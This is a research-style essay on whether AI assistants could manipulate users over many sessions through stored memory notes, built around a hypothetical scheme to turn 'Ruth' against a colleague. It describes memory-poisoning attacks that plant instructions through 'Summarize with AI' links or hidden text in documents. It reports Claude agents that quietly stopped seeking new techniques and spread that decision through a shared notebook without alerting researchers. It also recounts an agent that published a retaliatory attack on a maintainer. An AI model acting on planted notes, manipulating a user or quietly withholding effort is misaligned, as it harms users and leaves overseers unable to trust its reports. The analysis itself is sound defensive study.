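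*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that enrolled 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it anything from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics, and to talk to a model that either received summaries of their earlier conversations (999 people) or did not (997).

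When asked whether the AI seemed to remember them, people whose model had memory answered 84 out of 100 on average, compared with 33 for those whose model had none. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the model, or on their wellbeing. On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, memory moved ratings 3 points towards friend, while the warm versions scored 14 points higher than the cold ones. Even among people whose model had no memory, the warmer versions seemed more personalised.

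Warmth lost some of its appeal over time. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People also felt less understood over the weeks, although they became sadder about each week's conversations ending. Charm might therefore work less well for a manipulator in week four, even if the target had become more attached.

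Kirk and colleagues also collected data on influence, which is distinct from attachment, including weekly tasks in which participants discussed moral dilemmas and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. They left the results for a separate paper, which doesn't seem to have appeared yet. It would be valuable to compare participants whose model had memory with those whose model didn't. The comparison might also detect some strategy, since a model with memory could learn from one week's discussion of the bonus and try something else the next.

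The other trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), is closer to Ruth's situation. The researchers, also mostly at Google DeepMind, had 992 people spend 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a model for advice about their relationships, including how to set boundaries and repair strained ones. They randomly assigned each person to a model with no memory, a model with summaries of their earlier conversations, or a model with a profile from a questionnaire.

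People felt closer to the model with each session, by about 0.15 points on the researchers' scale, or 0.6 points from the first day to the last. Memory added only 0.03 points on average, with a margin of error of about 0.25 points. Ratings of the model's competence and usefulness also rose at about the same rate with or without memory.

After the last session, the trial tested compliance by having the model suggest unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People whose model had memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than people whose model had none. They accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this was one of many exploratory results that the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests they ran. In another exploratory result, the number of personal details people revealed rose faster when the model had memory, which could help a manipulator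 by giving it more information to record.

After the first session, people in the memory group were less inclined to follow the model's advice than people in the control group, although the model had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the prompts may explain this, because only the personalised models had instructions on how to tailor their replies. The trial therefore compared memory plus those instructions with neither, so it could not isolate the effect of memory.

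The researchers planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. A more basic limit is that the model was only meant to give advice. Five days of memory didn't make people noticeably closer to a benign assistant, but one designed to turn them against someone might use the same summaries more effectively.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, is less relevant because it mainly measured psychosocial outcomes, such as emotional dependence and problematic use. In the trial, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The results can show harm from long use, but not whether a chatbot could persuade someone of a view it had chosen in advance.

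### Notes on which tactics worked

Neither of the trials that randomised memory gave the model a plan to carry from one session to the next. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system that tries to persuade someone over several conversations and does carry something like a strategy forward. It keeps a summary of each session and notes on which tactics worked, how receptive the person seems to be underneath, and what concessions came up. It also builds a library of lessons about persuading different types of people. However, the tests measured the quality of the system's dialogue, not changes in people's beliefs.

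Removing the session summaries lowered *MERIT*'s score from a judge to 2.24, and removing any one of the other three kinds of note lowered it to between 2.54 and 2.57. Two rival systems that also learn from experience scored 2.83 and 2.79, higher than *MERIT* did with any one kind of note removed.

*MERIT* attributes this to each kind of note holding something that the others can't replace. But a system built to read four kinds of note may simply work poorly when one is missing, which would also explain why three of the drops were almost the same size. Either way, the result suggests that notes on tactics can change what a persuader writes. No published trial with human participants seems to have tested whether they would change the mind of someone like Ruth.

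### Trust from ordinary help

Like the blackmailer that Dassanayake and colleagues imagined, Ruth's assistant would not need a plan until the end. It could help with her emails and slides for eleven conversations, with no ulterior motive, and start criticising Tomas only in the twelfth. By then she might believe things it said that she would have questioned in the first week.

If this works, it weakens inability arguments more than the notes argument does. The assistant wouldn't need a long coherence span, or even notes, because Ruth would remember how helpful it had been. Notes would still supply facts about Tomas, but Ruth could also supply them by complaining about him that day.

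The longer trials fit this possibility fairly well. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial, people became more willing over time to follow the model's advice, whether or not it had memory. People in the control and memory groups also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, which in Ruth's case would leave fewer people to tell her that the assistant was wrong about Tomas. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a 28-day trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT, found that emotional support from the AI shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose it. The romance-baiting trial fits too, since six days of friendly attention followed by one request might have worked without a subtler plan.

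But exposure may not have caused these changes. Everyone in the five-day trial had the same number of sessions, so there was no group with less exposure for comparison. Kirk and colleagues had a separate group who talked to the model only once. At the end, people who had talked to it for a month had about twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to it as people in that group, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two groups at random.

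Trust in one kind of advice may not carry over to another, either. Ruth might rely on the assistant completely for slides and still think it shouldn't judge her colleagues. The request in the romance-baiting trial was to install a harmless app, which is much easier to agree to than dropping Tomas from a presentation.

### A trial that could isolate strategy

A trial could separate the effects of exposure, knowledge and strategy by giving an assistant the same aim throughout and varying its notes. The aim would have to be harmless, so researchers could invent teammates for each volunteer rather than have the assistant work against real colleagues. Each volunteer would solve online puzzles with two teammates, played by researchers following equivalent scripts, and would talk to the assistant about the puzzles twice a week for six weeks. The assistant would try to get the volunteer to choose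 one particular teammate for a final round with a cash prize.

The researchers would assign volunteers at random to five groups.

| Group | When the assistant pursues its aim | What its notes contain |
|---|---|---|
| Single chat | In its only conversation, just before the choice | Nothing |
| No notes | In all twelve conversations | Nothing |
| Facts | In all twelve | What the volunteer has said |
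| Facts and plan | In all twelve | The same facts, plus the assistant's plan, what it has tried and what to do next |
| Late start | Only in the twelfth | What the volunteer has said |

The difference between "single chat" and "no notes" would measure the effect of exposure, adding facts would measure the effect of knowledge, and adding the plan would measure the effect of strategy. If "late start" did as well as "facts and plan", ordinary helpfulness would be enough. A separate program should write the facts so that the assistant couldn't include its plan in them. To avoid the problem in *Tailored to you*, every assistant should have the same instructions apart from its aim and notes.

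The main outcome would be which teammate the volunteer chose. Neither choice is correct, so the analysis would not have to adjust for whether the AI was right. The fourth experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared an AI persuader's success before it had a track record with its success after a run of helpful answers. That analysis did need the adjustment, because in cases of disagreement the persuader was right 63% of the time in the early trials and 49% in the late ones.

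If half the volunteers in one group chose the favoured teammate and 60% did in another, the trial would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 1,950 people across five groups, slightly fewer than Kirk and colleagues enrolled. Detecting a rise from 50% to only 55% would take about 7,800 people in total. Both totals would have to be higher to allow for dropouts.

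Volunteers would need to consent to a study that might mislead them, be free to leave at any time, and hear the truth as soon as they had made their choice. Gressel and colleagues used similar safeguards, including daily human checks of the conversations and an offer to delete people's data. Telling volunteers the truth immediately would make it hard to measure how long the influence lasts, but leaving them suspicious of an innocent teammate for another month would be difficult to justify.

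If the model influenced people clearly more with "facts and plan" than with "facts", that would be the first direct evidence that a written strategy helps a model influence people. If the two groups showed similar results, the model might have been unable to use its plan, or might not have needed a written one. The "no notes" group would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that did much better with facts than without them would be making good use of its notes.

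## What assistants' stored memories contain and how they change replies

Some people who have used an assistant with memory for months have let researchers read the notes it saved about them. These notes contain much of what a manipulator would want to know about its target. Whether they could also store a manipulator's plan depends on what the software keeps, how often it rewrites the notes, and who reads them.

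### About 32 memories each

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. The donors had obtained their histories under European data protection law, which gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. They came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and nearly all lived in the US or Europe. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. When ChatGPT saves a memory to its list, it calls an internal tool, which leaves a record in the history. The researchers used these records to recover 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the donors, or about 32 each.

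They searched the user's message before each memory for words such as "remember" or "save" and found an explicit request in only 84 cases. As far as this search could tell, ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted. The search terms they list are in English, though 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests, but probably not many. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) ran a similar search on 7,051 memories from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their search covered four languages and allowed for misspellings, but still found no request behind 95% of the memories. OpenAI has written that saved memories relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember something, but these histories suggest that ChatGPT usually saved memories without such an instruction.

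Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o label memories that described a mental state, such as an emotion, a desire or a belief. It applied this label to 52% of memories, and on a sample its labels matched those of human coders 93% of the time. These memories are not necessarily intimate, because almost three-quarters of them recorded desires, a category that includes any preference or goal, such as wanting a quieter keyboard. But some of the examples are very personal. One describes the user as fearing failure, particularly in big career decisions. Another describes the user as relying heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

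On average, 84% of a memory's words also appear in the user's messages or earlier memories. The researchers describe this figure as the share of memories directly grounded in what the user had said. Word overlap is a weak test of accuracy, since "Ruth blames Tomas" and "Tomas blames Ruth" contain the same words. Because earlier memories count, an error copied from one memory to the next also looks well grounded. When the researchers compared each memory with only the message that had triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

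In a second, more informative check, GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of the memories directly or in other words, that another 14% followed logically, and that 9% had weak support or none. Some of the 9% came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. In other cases, ChatGPT inferred too much. For example, one person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that they liked Nirvana.

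None of this shows why ChatGPT saved a memory. A list of someone's fears and wishes would look the same whether the assistant had saved it to help them or to manipulate them. The labels describe the user's mind, and even "intentions" refers to what the user intends. Dash and colleagues had no label for the assistant's aims and don't report looking for any. They also didn't test how the memories affected later replies.

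These lists contain what the model has learned about Ruth, but no goal, next step, or record of what the assistant has already told her.

Stored notes could still do some harm even if the assistant had no plan. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT recorded passing complaints as lasting traits. For example, a question about a cough could become a note that the user has a persistent cough. Similarly, if Ruth complained about Tomas after one bad afternoon, the assistant could record that as her lasting opinion of him.

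### Notes that make a model agree

*PersistBench*, which Pulipaka and colleagues ran on 18 models, measures how models use such notes. Each test case gives the model roughly ten memories about an invented user and then a new question. In 200 cases, some of the memories are irrelevant to the question, and the model fails if they distort its answer. In another 200, the memories record the user's beliefs or self-image, the question calls for an objective answer, and the model fails if it defers to the user. A further 100 cases check that the model can use a memory when it should. Another language model scores the answers.

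The median failure rate was 53% for irrelevant memories and 97.8% for deferring to the user. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, at 4% and 59%. Three models, including Gemini 3 Pro, deferred to the user in every case.

Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these rates don't describe everyday use. They also gave each model three attempts at each case and counted the case as a failure if any answer was bad. Even so, a model that fails 97.8% of cases must give a bad answer at least 72% of the time, because three answers that are each acceptable 28% of the time are all acceptable only 2.2% of the time. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

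The memories themselves caused much of the problem. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between cases, models failed the tests involving irrelevant memories 2 to 12 times less often. Removing the memories also substantially reduced deference to the user.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real people's conversations instead of invented memories. For two weeks, 38 US students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini their ordinary questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten stories about everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The stories came from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't at least hint that the person was wrong.

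Each model answered with no information about the student, with the student's full conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no information | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
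| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the models, a short profile had much more effect than the conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the information about the student. The result for GPT 5.1 shows that memory doesn't have to make a model sycophantic.

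Both studies support part of the notes argument's fourth premise, that a model will act on its notes. Stored text often changes models' answers, even when it shouldn't. But the text in these studies described the user, and a model that readily adopts a user's opinions might still refuse to adopt a harmful goal.

Sycophantic assistants also tend to favour what the user already thinks. If Ruth likes Tomas, her notes will include that, and a sycophantic assistant will tell her how lucky she is to work with him. This works against a manipulator trying to turn her against Tomas, at least until she starts to complain about him. Neither study measured whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

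Filtering the notes can reduce the problem, but a strict filter would make the memory feature nearly useless. Pulipaka and colleagues supplied only memories whose wording closely matched the question. With the strictest filter, deference to the user fell from 88% to 14%, but the models failed 97% of the cases where they needed a memory. A filter that strict would also deprive a manipulator of most of its notes.

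### What users can see and delete

Ruth's chances of finding a written plan depend on the product. Anthropic lets users read every file in Claude's memory. ChatGPT has moved from a list of separate memories to a summary, though users can switch back to the list where that option is available. OpenAI says details may be missing from the summary because they are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. ChatGPT can also show sources under a reply, such as an old chat it drew on, but it may not list everything that shaped the reply.

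Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, measured how much of an assistant's memory users can't see. In June and July 2026, they created two fictional users with 83 personal details each and had them chat with five assistants. They then compared the details in each assistant's visible memory with those they could extract by asking about each detail. The results below are from chats in which the fictional users didn't use phrases such as "remember this", with the assistants' access to old chats turned off.

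| Assistant | Details in visible memory | Details recovered by specific questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% |
| Copilot | 0% | 35% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30% |

The percentages are rough because they are based on only two fictional users. OpenAI was also replacing its memory system at the time, so the ChatGPT figures may not describe the current system well. But the differences between products are large. Claude saved the fewest details and showed all of them, while ChatGPT saved far more and showed just over half.

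Asking the assistant isn't a good substitute for reading its memory. When the researchers asked ChatGPT a general question about what it remembered, it gave 31% of the details, less than half of what specific questions recovered. To learn more, Ruth would have to know what to ask. And if her assistant were manipulating her, she couldn't rely on it to answer honestly.

Jarin and colleagues looked for facts that the fictional users had disclosed, not for aims or tactics, so the hidden part of these memories isn't evidence of hidden plans. But because that part is hidden, a user who found nothing suspicious in the rest couldn't rule out such a plan.

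Deletion was also incomplete. After the researchers deleted everything, the leakage rate for specific questions was still 27% for ChatGPT, 24% for Copilot and 13% for Replika. It was below 1% for Claude and zero for Gemini, though Gemini still revealed a few details in response to indirect questions. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time, which could explain some of ChatGPT's leakage. To remove a fact completely, ChatGPT users may have to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any files that mention it, and disconnect any app that contains it. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place.

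Ruth would probably find it easier to delete a plan than a profile. If she deletes "Ruth finds Tomas unreliable", the software may reconstruct it from old chats in which she complained about him. It couldn't recover "Next: suggest that Tomas is undermining her" from old chats unless the assistant had stated it in one, so the model would have to come up with the plan again.

### What developers can log

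Developers who build agents can see much more than Ruth can. Anthropic's agent service logs every change to a memory and lets developers export the files, restore an earlier version, and limit which agents may write to a store. For example, they can make a company-wide store read-only while allowing an agent to write notes about each user.

Such a log could expose a scheme that no single note would reveal. "Ruth hates lateness" and "Tomas missed a deadline" are unremarkable on their own, but if the log showed that the assistant had saved nine of Tomas's faults over six weeks and deleted the two notes in his favour, an investigator would want to know why. The log would also show whether a note existed before the assistant's behaviour changed.

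It is less clear how much a company could reconstruct in a consumer app. OpenAI says it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. The scheme against Ruth lasts 42 days, so if the assistant used a note in the first week and then deleted it, the log of it could be gone before she dropped Tomas from the presentation. OpenAI may have other records, such as the conversations, but these would show only what the assistant had said to her.

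The developer of an app with a million users is also unlikely to open Ruth's notes unless she complains, and she won't complain if she thinks the assistant is giving her good advice.

### How often users check

There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how often people read their assistant's memories. Most people could read theirs in a few minutes, since the lists averaged 32 entries in Dash and colleagues' study and nine in Zaman and Hoque's.

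Users may not know when an assistant has saved a new memory. In their own tests, Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT didn't always display its "memory updated" notice after saving something, and that a user had to go through several layers of settings to check.

The students in Jain and colleagues' study could delete any exchange they didn't want the researchers to have. Only 6 of the 38 did so, removing 14 of roughly 3,400 exchanges. This is weak evidence about how people treat stored memories, because deleting a chat from a study is different from inspecting a list of notes, and most of the students may have had nothing to hide. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), two users of AI companions (chatbots designed for friendship or romance) discussed inspecting, changing or deleting stored memories, though people attached to a companion have more reason to look at its memories than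 people who want help with slides.

An experiment could provide the missing figure. With volunteers' general consent, researchers would add a harmless false line, such as "prefers window seats", to each person's memory list and count how many people noticed it within six weeks. For a second group, the line would read like an instruction, such as "Next: recommend the window seat again". Comparing the groups would show whether people notice a plan more readily than a wrong fact.

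Even a careful reader could miss a plan disguised as true facts. To detect it, Ruth would have to notice what was missing from the notes, such as the evening Tomas stayed late to fix her slides.

### Where a plan could survive

An agent's own files are the easiest place to keep a plan, because the text stays the same until something edits it. If the developer makes the files read-only, the model can't record its progress there, but it could still follow a plan that someone else put in them.

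A list of saved facts is also stable. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, saved memories stay until the user deletes them, whereas details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as helpful. A plan saved in such a list would have to look like a fact about Ruth. "Ruth benefits from keeping a record of problems at work" might pass as one, but it would give the assistant very little information in the next session about why the record mattered.

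Size limits are a minor obstacle to storing a plan, which needs only a couple of sentences, but they matter more for the record of what has happened so far. People in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of chatbots that users had set up for themselves, noticed that their chatbots forgot some conversations because of OpenAI's memory limit. An assistant that forgot the fifth conversation might praise Tomas again just after Ruth had started to doubt him. Old chats are less restricted now because OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can draw from them.

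Automatic rewriting is a bigger obstacle. Suppose software rewrites Ruth's summary after every conversation, and a line about the assistant's next step has a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite. Its chance of surviving all eleven handoffs is 31%. Ruth's complaints about Tomas would be much more likely to survive, because she repeats them every week. The assistant can't repeat its plan in the same way without telling her about it. OpenAI's system also updates memories as time passes, so that a trip planned for July is later recorded as having happened. It might therefore drop a next step once its date had passed.

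Some companion agents keep notes that fall between a profile and a plan. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes several whose models write about the relationship as well as the user. Psycheros's software instructs the model to select first-person memories for their emotional tone and significance to the relationship. Another agent's notes record how the relationship is developing and how the user responds when the agent contacts them. Ombre-Brain stores a reason for keeping each memory and can archive low-scoring ones.

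A model with such notes may still use them badly. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* was role-playing a life-or-death scene when the companion dropped it to soothe a fear of thunder it had remembered. Still, an agent could use a journal like this in its next session to see what it has tried and how the person reacted, which the ChatGPT lists mostly leave out. Someone would only have to add a goal to turn the journal into notes for a manipulation scheme.

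## Reported incidents in which stored notes shaped later behaviour

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had found 31 companies trying to promote themselves by adding a goal of their own to the memories of other people's assistants. This is one of several incidents in which stored notes changed, or may have changed, how an assistant or agent behaved. An incident resembles the scheme against Ruth only if a later session acted on a note, a person's mind changed as a result, and there was a plan behind it. Who wrote the note also matters, because a plan that people supply is not evidence that a model could come up with one.

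### Companies that ask to be remembered

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the reader's assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request also included an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. Its researchers spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services.

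Every case involved a legitimate business, and one of the businesses sold security products. In the most aggressive prompts, businesses tried to store whole paragraphs of advertising, including product features. Free tools now generate the buttons, and their makers advertise the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief asks an assistant to compare cloud providers, then signs a contract worth millions with a company that had planted a note weeks earlier. The researchers counted attempts but don't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether anyone bought anything because of it. They report that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer worked when they tried them.

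The plan came from a marketing department rather than the model. The same sentence has the same effect in every session, so nobody has to record progress or decide on a next step, and the model's coherence span hardly matters. Someone who wanted Tomas's job could try the same thing by sending Ruth a document with a hidden request for her assistant to remember that she finds him unreliable. The assistant might then slant its advice for months without any aim of its own.

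The rival can't adapt a planted line like this to events, though. If Ruth defends Tomas in the fifth conversation, the rival doesn't hear about it. Ruth might also find the line. Microsoft advises people to check their assistant's memories and delete any they don't remember creating. That would work better against "this company is a trusted source" than against an opinion Ruth could plausibly have expressed on a bad day.

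### How often a planted note works

Laboratory tests have measured some of what Microsoft couldn't count. Pulipaka and colleagues planted false notes about users by hiding instructions in ordinary material such as news articles, legal filings and code, then checked whether the notes affected later conversations. They tried 700 combinations of document and false note, and counted an attempt as a success only if the saved note had the intended meaning.

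GPT-5.5 saved the false notes up to 99.8% of the time, and Kimi K2.6 up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of 200 notes designed to change what an agent does.

The researchers then tested 400 of the false notes in new sessions that did not include the original document. Half of the notes were about the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should behave. For these, they used a conversation of three to six turns to check whether the assistant's replies reflected the notes. The other half were about actions, and they tested these on an agent in a simulated environment.

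For assistants whose memory is managed by a separate program, Pulipaka and colleagues combined the rates for saving, retrieving and using a note. By this measure, the attacker got the intended behaviour in 41% to 74% of the conversation tests, and in up to 66% of the agent tests when the new task was related to the planted aim. It is less clear how often an agent acts on a false note it has retrieved. The paper's abstract gives this rate as 60% to 89%, but its introduction gives the same range for how often the notes were retrieved.

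A rate for one later conversation may understate the danger to someone who uses an assistant twice a week. The assistant has to save the note only once, and every relevant conversation afterwards is another chance for the note to be retrieved and take effect.

These results support the fourth premise of the notes argument, that a later session will receive the notes and act on them. But the notes were disguised as facts about the user. The paper's examples include a note that the user prefers a certain brand of drink and another that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The second could do real damage, yet a model that follows it appears to be doing what the user asked. A model might accept "Ruth would rather work without Tomas" for the same reason. The tests don't show whether a model would act on "make Ruth distrust Tomas", which is clearly not Ruth's own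 wish.

They also measured what the assistants did, not whether a person would have gone along with it. Some defences made the models less likely to save false notes, but worked unevenly across models and against attackers who adapted to them.

### Qualms in a shared notebook

In an episode that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report, a model itself wrote a note that other agents then followed. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) gives a detailed account.

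In a controlled safety research setting, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that would look harmless to monitors but make a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to a program that scored them. The researchers rarely interacted with the agents and mostly followed the scores, the datasets and the agents' summaries.

One agent reasoned that the task amounted to getting bad data past safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish existing ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook. The scores continued to look normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that the decision had spread to several later agents.

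The agents kept refining the old methods throughout, so calling this a strike would be an exaggeration. A news item on Webull describes them as refusing parts of the task, and the blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic itself called these "partial refusals on safety work".

This is the most interesting incident for the notes argument because several agents seem to have adopted an aim from a note. It is also at least a partial example of objections spreading through notes, which Redwood Research had called speculative.

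However, all the agents were copies of Claude with the same task. If one copy had qualms about it, others might have had the same qualms without reading the note, just as a clever manipulator might work out the same scheme independently in every session. Anthropic could check this by running the job again with only that note deleted. If the new agents kept looking for new techniques, the note probably caused the earlier agents to stop.

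The aim was also easy to adopt because developers train models to be wary of requests that look harmful, so later agents were already inclined to do what the entry encouraged. A note proposing to turn Ruth against a colleague would have to overcome that training. An agent that agrees with "we have decided not to do this because it seems wrong" might well object to "we have decided to deceive Ruth".

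Anthropic argued earlier that someone would probably notice a plan spreading to hundreds of copies. In this episode, a single decision reached several copies, and the researchers took three days to notice it, even though it was in a notebook they could open. They noticed only because they had an idea of how fast the work should go. Ruth has no similar idea of how quickly her opinion of Tomas should change.

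thezvi considers the episode a failure of process, and perhaps of trust, more than a sign of misalignment. On this view, a model that won't do a task should refuse openly, which means that it needs to have that option. It is hard to tell whether the first agent was hiding anything. It didn't alert the researchers, but it did write its decision down where they could read it.

The blog post also raises the possibility that future agents will stop writing their reasons in shared text, which would make such an episode harder to investigate. It might also make the decision less likely to spread, because the next agent would have no reasons to agree with. But an agent could write "stick to refining known techniques, which score better" and get the same result without mentioning a qualm, and no one reading that line would suspect a refusal.

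The researchers had a mistaken impression of the work for three days, but nothing in these accounts suggests that any agent set out to change their minds.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun tried to damage the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent's instructions and memories in text files, which the agent reads when a session starts. Shambaugh had rejected the agent's code change because the project wanted a human contributor for that job. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It later published an apology.

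The agent's owner eventually came forward anonymously and released the file that described its personality, which included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. The owner said the agent was supposed to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The owner denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it went online.

The persistent file therefore seems to have shaped the agent's temperament but not its choice of target, which came from the rejection. An instruction not to back down makes a hostile reply more likely, but many people given the same instruction could write a polite appeal. Nobody seems to have run the same model many times with and without the file to compare how often it replies with hostility. It is also unclear who wrote some of the file, because an OpenClaw agent can edit its own personality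 file and the owner couldn't say how some of the lines got there.

Shambaugh didn't accept the code, but he estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, so the post may have influenced some readers. The post was a single act of retaliation, though, and an agent could research and write it in one session. This agent attacked as soon as it had a grievance, whereas the scheme against Ruth depends on patience.

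The owner's role complicates any inability argument. A developer might show that its model never forms a grudge under the standard system prompt, but an owner can add a few lines to a file and leave the agent running. The owner in this case said they did this without intending to harm the person the agent attacked.

### Lawsuits that mention memory

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI have also blamed ChatGPT's memory for serious harm, though their claims remain allegations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August. They allege that it designed GPT-4o to make users psychologically dependent through features that included a persistent memory full of intimate personal details. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025 also cited persistent memory, along with the model's displays of empathy and its tendency to agree with users.

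OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. In its response to the court, it argued that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It called the situations in the November lawsuits heartbreaking, and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

Another lawsuit is closer to Ruth's case because it concerns distrust of a particular person. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions over many conversations and portrayed the people around him, including his mother, as enemies. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the son used ChatGPT's memory feature, which let the same story continue from one chat to the next. OpenAI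 again called the case heartbreaking and pointed to the same work on distress.

These lawsuits allege that the company's strategy was to keep people talking. None of the allegations, even if true, describes a model that planned anything. The assistant seems to have drifted, like the second assistant in Ruth's story, which had no aim and simply agreed with her complaints.

The effects of memory are also hard to separate from those of long conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This can happen within one session, without stored notes. Someone who talks to an assistant for hours every day also gets a great deal of exposure, and the trials that randomly switched memory on or off found few clear effects beyond those of exposure. Those trials lasted at most four weeks and tested general populations, so they can't settle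 what happens to a person in crisis over several months.

Court cases could eventually produce better evidence than press reports. If OpenAI still has the conversations, the memories from the time and the same version of the model, an expert could regenerate the disputed replies many times, with and without the stored notes. A large difference between the two sets would show that the notes had changed what ChatGPT wrote, but not what the person would have done if they had read something else.

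### Cases that nobody reports

We can't infer from incidents like these how often stored notes shape behaviour, because people report only what they notice. The researchers opened the shared notebook because work was slow, and Shambaugh found out because the agent attacked him in public. A successful long-term scheme would give nobody a similar reason to investigate. But frightening stories about AI agents spread quickly, so the cases that do come to light may seem more common than they are. Only Microsoft's search produced anything like a count, and it covers prompts that companies sent out, not notes that assistants saved.

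A developer could get a better estimate by searching its users' stored notes. Anthropic has done something similar with conversations. In August, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* disclosed that a filter for biological weapons had not been running for almost a year on a service where about 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations with the company's models. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the conversations it had kept. Staff checked 62 that the scan flagged as high-risk and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

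A similar scan of stored notes could look for next steps, tactics and remarks on how a user had reacted. It would raise privacy concerns, and it would miss a plan made up entirely of innocent-looking facts. But if it found a suspicious note, the developer could trace when the note first appeared and whether the user, an outsider, a separate program or the model had written it.

That last question remains open in practice, since none of these incidents includes a record of a model devising a plan to influence someone, saving it and returning to it in later sessions. The shared notebook comes closest because a model wrote an entry that others acted on, but the entry was about which work to avoid.
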